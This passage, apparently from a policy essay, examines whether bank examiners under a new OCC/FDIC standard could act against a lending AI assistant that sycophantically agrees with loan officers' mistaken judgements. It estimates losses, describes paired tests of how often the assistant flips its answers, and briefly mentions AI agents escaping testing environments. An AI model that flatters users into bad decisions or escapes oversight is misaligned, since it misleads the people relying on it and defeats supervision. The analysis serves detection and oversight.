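This is right about the interest rates but too optimistic about the bank. After April 2022, the bank's own model showed much less risk. To issue an MRA, an examiner would first have had to reject the new deposit assumption, and a dispute about how well a bank has supported an assumption can easily look like one about process and documentation. The OCC and FDIC conclude from the failure that supervisors should concentrate on material financial risks, whereas Federal Reserve staff had said that a higher burden of proof helped slow them down. Both could be true, but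 the new rule addresses only the lack of focus on material risks and probably makes the burden of proof heavier.

The OCC accepts that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks, though it considers this unlikely.

In October 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to scrap the new limits on bank examiners. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports her warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with growing AI risks. The limits may hinder action on sycophancy more than on cyberattacks. The agencies say a serious cybersecurity weakness can meet the new standard, because attackers commonly exploit such weaknesses and the costs are obvious. They give no comparable example for bad advice, whose costs are spread over many loans and several years.

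### Cases about AI

Outsiders can't tell whether an examiner has ever criticised a bank because its AI assistant gave staff bad advice, since matters requiring attention (MRAs) are confidential. Public cases that come fairly close have involved other firms and other faults.

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over its use of AI in lending decisions. Her office alleged that Earnest hadn't tested its models for unfair effects on some groups of applicants, and that it had trained a model on discretionary human decisions. The second allegation resembles sycophancy in one way, because a model trained on people's judgements can repeat their mistakes back to them in what looks like independent analysis. But the alleged fault was in how the model treated applicants and didn't depend on what staff said to it.

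The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the hedge fund manager Two Sigma $90 million in January 2025. Employees had identified weaknesses in the controls on its investment models years before the firm fixed them, and in the meantime a staff member made unauthorised changes. The employees who understood the problem lacked the influence to get it fixed sooner. In 2024 the SEC also penalised two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI. A bank might face a similar charge if it told investors its assistant gave independent advice when its own tests showed otherwise.

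Bank supervisors have mostly asked about AI dangers more dramatic than sycophancy. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank fear AI could soon seriously disrupt financial markets, so they are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

### The state attorneys general

State attorneys general have addressed sycophancy more directly. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to let independent auditors test their models for these faults and publish the findings. They were mainly concerned about harm to children and other vulnerable people, but a bank that buys a model from one of these companies would also benefit from the audits.

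In a second letter, sent to Congress in September 2026, 26 attorneys general called for a comprehensive regulatory framework immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). They warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system" (Connecticut Daily Intel, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). The immediate reason for the letter was a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments, so it is weaker evidence of concern about advice than the first letter.

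State attorneys general can't easily replace bank examiners. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a state may sue a national bank to enforce valid state law but may not supervise it. An attorney general who suspected a problem with the loan assistant could therefore sue, but couldn't routinely review the bank's test results and loan files as the OCC can. State consumer law also fits this case poorly, because the borrower is a company and much of the loss falls on the bank.

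### What would turn the fault into a finding

Suppose an OCC examiner suspects that the loan assistant agrees with officers who are wrong. To issue an MRA, she must show that the bank is doing something imprudent and that material financial harm could reasonably follow.

An examiner would do better to criticise the loans than the bank's failure to test for sycophancy. The OCC and FDIC list poor underwriting as a practice that can be unsafe or unsound, and lenders widely agree that a cost that recurs every year shouldn't be treated as a one-off. They don't widely agree that a bank must test for sycophancy. The agencies say that prudent operation doesn't require best practice, and a test that no bank is known to run would count as best practice at most. The agencies reserve the right to call a widespread practice imprudent, but an examiner would need a strong case to use that power for the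 first time against an AI assistant.

The harm also has to be material. In the earlier example, a 12% flip rate leads the bank to make 18 loans a year on a false basis, at an expected cost of about $1.1 million. A bank with $50 billion in assets might earn $500 million a year, so the cost would be about 0.2% of its earnings, which is too small to count as material.

However, the test for an MRA includes reasonably foreseeable conditions, which the agencies say can cover a range of outcomes and not only the most likely one. A recession is surely among them. After three years the bank has 54 of these loans. If a recession makes them 20 percentage points more likely to default than they would have been with sound add-backs, and the bank loses $2 million on each default, the extra loss is

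$$54 \times 0.20 \times \$2 \text{ million} = \$21.6 \text{ million}$$

Whether that is material depends on what the examiner compares it with.

| What the assistant gets wrong | Extra loss in a recession | Share of the bank's yearly earnings | Share of a lending business that earns $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-backs only | $21.6 million | 4% | 22% |
| Add-backs and four similar judgements | $108 million | 22% | 108% |

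An examiner would struggle to justify an MRA over add-backs if she considered only the bank as a whole, but she would have a reasonable case if she considered the lending business. The case would be strong if the assistant were equally unreliable on several kinds of judgement, so she would want the bank to run its paired test on more than add-backs.

The bank would probably reply that a second person approves every loan. The agencies consider controls that compensate for a weakness, so the examiner also needs to know how many bad add-backs approvers catch.

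Under the rule, an examiner must base an MRA on "objective facts and sound reasoning". A paired test would supply the facts, but a bank has little incentive to run one if the result could be used against it. If the bank doesn't run the test, the examiner has only a suspicion. This disincentive to test is the rule's worst effect on sycophancy. The agencies could reduce it by promising to treat a bank more leniently if it finds the problem itself and fixes it promptly.

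The examiner could also run a small test herself. She could take 20 old add-backs that the assistant rejects when asked neutrally, then ask about each again while stating a mistaken opinion. An assistant with a 12% flip rate would change at least one answer in 92% of such tests ($1 - 0.88^{20}$). One flip wouldn't prove much, because an assistant that errs by chance 2% of the time would also produce at least one in a third of such tests. But it would give her a good reason to ask the bank what a larger test would show.

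An examiner might also find a problem with the assistant by accident, since examiners already reread samples of loan files. If several memos had the same unjustified add-back and a note that the officer had checked it with the assistant, she would see a pattern of bad underwriting and have good reason to suspect that the assistant contributed to it.

Examiners can issue an MRA for a violation of banking law even without material financial harm. The OCC and FDIC plan to use this power only for substantive violations, including those that make a bank's books more than minimally inaccurate. If bad add-backs led a bank to grade weak loans as sound, its quarterly reports to regulators might be wrong. It would take a lot of misgraded loans to make the error more than minimal, but the examiner wouldn't have to predict a recession to issue the MRA.

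Discrimination is another possible violation. If loan officers are more optimistic about applicants of one race and the assistant's answers reflect that optimism, it would help those applicants more than others, even if it treated everyone alike when asked neutrally. The OCC and FDIC count the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, as a banking law. But they don't issue MRAs for violations of it or other federal consumer financial laws at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has that role. The banks with the most AI users are all above that size.

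The fifth condition is therefore only partly met. Supervisors can ask about sycophancy at any time, and Harker is right that they have usable tools. They can compel a bank to act if they can tie the assistant to large foreseeable losses or to a violation of law. If the bank has never run the test, they will usually have to make that connection from loans that have already gone bad.
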